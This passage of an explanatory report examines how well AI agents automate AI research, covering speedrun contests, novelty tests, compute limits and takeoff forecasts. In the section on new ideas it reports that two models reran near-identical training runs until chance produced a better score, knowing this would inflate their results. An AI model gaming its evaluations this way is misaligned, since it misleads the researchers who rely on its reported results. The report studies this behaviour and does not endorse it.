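Most of the changes adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 variants, mostly different values for the same few quantities, which looks like plain search. The contest's maintainer would have accepted around 70% of the two models' ideas but thought many would be of little use for training other models. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data. GPT-5.5 found it by diagnosing a problem, using its logs to check how long the training steps took.

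Human contributors also search over attempts. The two who were interviewed said that most of their time went into ideas that failed, but they used GPUs much more sparingly than the agents did. Together they had set 25 records, and each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all of their records. In most of the agents' runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. METR thinks its own setup encouraged waste, because the agents always had 32 GPUs available.

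### Results from newer models

Later models get further. Prime Intellect, which sells computing power, reports in *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* on 153 runs by 18 models in a version of the contest that concerns the optimiser. It measures how much of the gap between a baseline and the human record each model closed. The table shows the best runs of five models.

| Model | Experiments | Days | Share of gap closed |
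|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 811 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Opus 5 | 292 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 427 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 489 | 3.7 | 8.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ran over three times as many experiments as Opus 5 but closed less of the gap, so the number of experiments does not explain the ranking. More search did seem to help Fable 5, which had closed about 41% of the gap after one day and doubled that over the following week.

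These runs cannot be compared directly with METR's because the contest is different, the runs vary in length, and the models used different scaffolds. Matching a human record is also easier than beating it, especially for a model that may have read about the techniques used to set the record.

Other recent evidence suggests that the July horizons are out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result. The experiment measured people and models working together, so it is only indirect evidence about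 agents on their own.

### When the task calls for a new idea

A speedrun gives an agent no reason to prefer an original idea to a well-chosen setting. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI explicitly asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 for a novel post-training technique and gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours to develop one. Post-training refines a language model after it has learned from large amounts of text. Epoch compared their results with those of a human-written paper that neither model had seen. In the paper's method, SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

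Sol's technique achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after Epoch adjusted for its slower training, and it appears to be copied from earlier methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. When they could not make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. This is a form of search, but it cannot find a better technique because the runs differ only by chance.

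The comparison sets a high standard for the models because Epoch chose a paper that had succeeded. Many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would have found nothing as good. A shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did not match the paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper in training.

*IdeaTaste* evaluates ideas separately from their execution by comparing 90,000 model-written proposals with the papers researchers published in 2026. Its human baseline is how closely those papers match one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that baseline in the literature they cited and 18% in the ideas they put forward.

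Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not solve this. Results levelled off well below the human level, much as repeated sampling fails on problems where a model almost never produces the right answer. To check whether the proposals that matched no human paper were good ideas nobody had pursued yet, the researchers had experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The unmatched proposals received the lowest ratings, so few are likely to be overlooked opportunities.

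The same narrowness appears within single runs. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of one agent on one task often levelled off at very different scores, and that much more compute did not close the gap. The candidates in each run, compared by what they did, stayed in a small region of the possible solutions, which Papailiopoulos calls an idea basin. A run's outcome therefore depended a good deal on its starting point.

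The proposed remedy is to split the run at intervals into several branches. Each branch keeps the files but starts with an empty conversation, and after a fixed time the agent continues from the branch with the best score. Across 13 long tasks, with the same total compute, this raised the average score by 66% over a single run and by 44% over the best of several independent runs. Both the selection and the fresh start may contribute. If the fresh start does, an agent's record of its own reasoning can keep it from moving far from its first idea, which is a drawback of the long sessions that worked so well for Malena.

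### Work that returns no score

Running hundreds of attempts makes sense only when something can score them, and much research has no such measure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, including planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard Epoch applies to people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the successors to those two, met the standard for an employee on any task.

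In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, which fits the prediction that agents search near known solutions. But they also relied on their first attempts rather than searching exhaustively. Hong also found that they preferred their own output to better human work, and an agent that overrates its first attempt has little reason to make another.

The contrast with the speedrun suggests that heavy search is partly a result of how the experiments are set up. METR's software prompted its agents to continue because they often declared themselves finished before they had tried very hard. Malena's scaffold does the same when the model stops early, and Jaffe and Sherburn's rules require a model to keep going until its budget runs out. GPT-5.5 wrote 650 variants of one program when it had a score to raise and an instruction to continue, but nobody has measured how many it would have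 written without the score and the instruction.

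## What follows for compute as a limit on automated research

If AI takes over most AI research, a shortage of researchers will no longer be the main constraint, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model. The supply of processors for experiments may then limit how fast research goes. The strength of that limit depends partly on how much experiment compute an agent needs for a given result, and there are two opposing arguments about this.

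### The case that compute will hold research back

The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. Agents make progress through many attempts.
2. Each attempt uses experiment compute.
3. Attempts at the scale of frontier models are expensive.

If all three hold, additional agents will mostly wait for processors.

The compute needed for a result is not fixed, because stronger agents make better use of their attempts. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, Opus 5.5 typically matched the best expert with less than half the GPU time. But it still ran about two dozen experiments, so even stronger agents depend on repeated attempts.

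Agents can also run fewer experiments by predicting results, but good predictions rely heavily on records of earlier experiments. Prediction therefore lets agents learn more from each experiment, but they still need to run new ones.

Researchers can save compute by testing ideas on small models and scaling up only the best. The Muon optimiser, for example, went from the NanoGPT speedrun to much larger models. But small tests may miss improvements that matter mainly at scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year in small training runs and 2.5 at the frontier. It also cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of released models.

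Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on how well extra research labour can make up for scarce compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times the labour gives 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times the labour gives 12.6 times. Returns diminish, but progress keeps growing without limit as labour is added. If every idea needed a fixed amount of compute, more labour would add nothing once all the processors were busy. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure which case is closer to reality was inconclusive.

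Informed guesses differ widely about how much faster researchers would have to work for overall AI progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests about five times as fast, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model described below, at about eight. Anthropic's estimate implies something like forty. A higher figure means that compute and other inputs hold research back more.

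The supply of compute is also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold each year, and more capable models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. But that growth could slow. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### The case that better researchers loosen the limit

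The optimistic argument also has three premises:

1. Stronger models need less experiment compute for the same result.
2. This trend will continue.
3. It carries over to research at frontier scale.

If the compute multiplier keeps doubling every three months, as it has since December 2025, it will grow 16-fold in a year, much faster than the stock of chips will. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 14 months, it would grow only 1.8-fold, so the argument depends heavily on the recent trend continuing.

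That stronger models need less compute is the best-supported premise, although the evidence comes from only eight tasks.

Whether the trend will continue is much less certain. It covers less than a year of releases, and the easy improvements may run out, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model. But Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training models specifically to choose good experiments. If so, training them to do so could keep the trend going even as other sources of improvement weaken.

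The third premise has the least evidence, because Jaffe and Sherburn's small, quickly scored tasks differ so much from research on large clusters. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This suggests that models' judgement is improving on real research too, but a win rate cannot be converted into GPU-hours saved.

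Defenders of the premise can point out that only the rate of improvement has to carry over to frontier research, not the level. Suppose Opus 5.5's multiplier were 0.5 on frontier research instead of 2.3. With a doubling every three months, later models would reach 2.3 there in under seven months. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores, an older and a newer model lost similar shares of their efficiency, which gives no sign that efficiency grows more slowly without a visible score. But two models are too few to rule out slower growth, and nobody has run the equivalent test on a large cluster.

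Progress could also carry over to only part of the work. Suppose that training a model has two stages, each using half the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, and no further improvement to it can bring the saving above 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, a burst of progress that fades once the other stage accounts for most of the compute. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures.

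If all three premises hold, better researchers loosen the limit, but compute still matters. In the simplest case, the useful amount of experiment compute is the physical amount times the multiplier. Doubling either has the same effect, and a company with twice the processors keeps its advantage over a rival with equally good agents.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

So far, better tools have not reduced the number of experiments that researchers run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's compute also grew significantly, so we cannot tell how much of the increase the agents caused. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

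On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the spare GPUs, as one would expect if compute were scarce, though the substitute work may have been less valuable.

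Anthropic has released figures on how it divides its own compute. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. Anthropic put AI's share of the research at 26%, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of research compute in the week of July 13 to 20.

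If the two figures refer to the same kind of work, AI-led research used about half the compute that its share of the work would suggest. Claude may use experiments sparingly, or people may keep the largest experiments for themselves. The figures cannot distinguish these explanations, because they do not measure what the compute achieved.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some outside evidence on whether compute is holding Anthropic back now. METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis). It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, ruled out faster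 growth in training compute as the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure, arguing that if AI makes researchers more productive, each GPU they use becomes more valuable. The company then has a strong incentive to buy more, so demand for compute may rise even as researchers use it more efficiently. In the formula above, doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and research compute doubles it. Allowing for this growth in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI and concludes that limits on research compute would be an effective form of regulation.

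### Where research judgement comes from

Agents may also need experiments to acquire good judgement in the first place. *Research is exploration*, a contribution to a debate on the forum LessWrong, treats research taste as a stock of know-how that loses value as a field moves on. A model could get a one-time boost from reading every textbook and expert interview, but the boost would be limited, and how limited is unclear. After that, the model would need new results to stay current. If a company cut back on experiments because its agents had become efficient, the agents' judgement might slowly go out of date.

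Wang and colleagues' results partly support this view, because records of past experiments improved a model's predictions far more than longer thinking did. Records from other training setups also helped, so know-how does carry over between setups to some extent.

The dependence on experience could also favour automated research. Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, and more feedback should improve their judgement. A human researcher learns mainly from a few projects, whereas a company could give every copy of a model the records of all the company's experiments. Models might then gain more judgement than people do from the same amount of experiment compute.

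The same post raises the question of how quickly the returns to extra reasoning about an experiment diminish. If they diminish slowly, companies could make up for scarce experiment compute by spending more on inference. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, forcing Opus 5.0 to think beyond its maximum setting produced an estimated gain equal to about six weeks of progress on the recent trend, though this may have been due to chance. That gain is modest, but a test of one model cannot show how quickly returns fall in general.

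### The AI Futures Model

Forecasters must estimate how fast research judgement improves, and their results are sensitive to that estimate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence, meaning much better performance than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this model, the speed of progress after coding is automated depends strongly on how quickly research taste improves.

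If taste improves fast enough, the model produces a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the last. The times (12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on) add up to 60 months, so in the model the contribution becomes infinite after five years. In practice, some other limit would apply first.

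Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their results would mean for this forecast. They measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in ECI. They used this rate in the forecasting model instead of the assumption made by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, and ran 10,000 simulations.

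| | Kokotajlo's assumption | Jaffe and Sherburn's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Probability of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The median moves from the middle of 2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that the recent rate will continue and will be the same on large clusters as on one GPU. It also assumes that abilities they did not measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, will improve just as quickly.

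The measurement is also less precise than the table suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.6-point estimate runs from 3.1 to 8.8, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure. Before GPT-5.2, a doubling took 15.7 points, so the same calculation a year earlier would have given a later date than his assumption did.

### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or more compute. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

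- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability** is about 6.5 ECI points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.72, the base of natural logarithms.
- **The effect of capability on research** is the growth in research effort that each extra ECI point brings.

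The last of these must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154. This means a model one point better would have to make research roughly 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. They spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and Opus 4.8, which gives ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09 per point. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also think the effect of each point has been rising, so the average may understate the current effect.

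The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a higher estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 0.073, below their estimate of 0.09.

Their calculation counts only the effect of capability on research labour. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second effect, which is that better judgement gets more out of each experiment. A doubling every 4.6 points raises effective experiment compute by ln 2 / 4.6, or 0.151 per point. This figure cannot be added directly to 0.09, because it applies only to the share of research spending used for AI-directed experiments.

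To see what the second effect could do, they imagine a laboratory in which AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a share s of spending goes to experiments and the rest to running AI researchers, progress sustains itself when

0.151s + γ(1 − s) > 0.154

γ (gamma) measures how much more research a unit of inference compute produces for each extra ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is between 0.15 and 0.3. If half the spending goes to experiments, γ only has to exceed 0.157, and almost the whole range does.

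The result is sensitive to both the measured rate and the degree of automation. The table applies the same condition to other values. In the last column, people, experiments and AI researchers each get a third of spending.

| ECI points per doubling | Rise in effective experiment compute per point | γ needed with full automation, half spent on experiments | γ needed with a third spent on people |
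|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (fast end of the interval) | 0.224 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 4.6 (estimate) | 0.151 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 8.8 (slow end of the interval) | 0.079 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 15.7 (before GPT-5.2) | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

With full automation, every row is within or below the plausible range for γ, but if a third of the money goes to people, only the row with the fastest rate is. The calculation also assumes that the rate on one GPU holds on large clusters and that the estimate of γ does not already include better judgement about experiments.

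Full automation is still some way off. At OpenAI, people set research priorities, and agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At Anthropic, AI-driven research used about 12% of research compute in July. If AI directed 12% of experiments, and experiments made up half of research spending, better judgement would add only about 0.009 to the estimate of 0.09. Models' advice to human researchers could add more.
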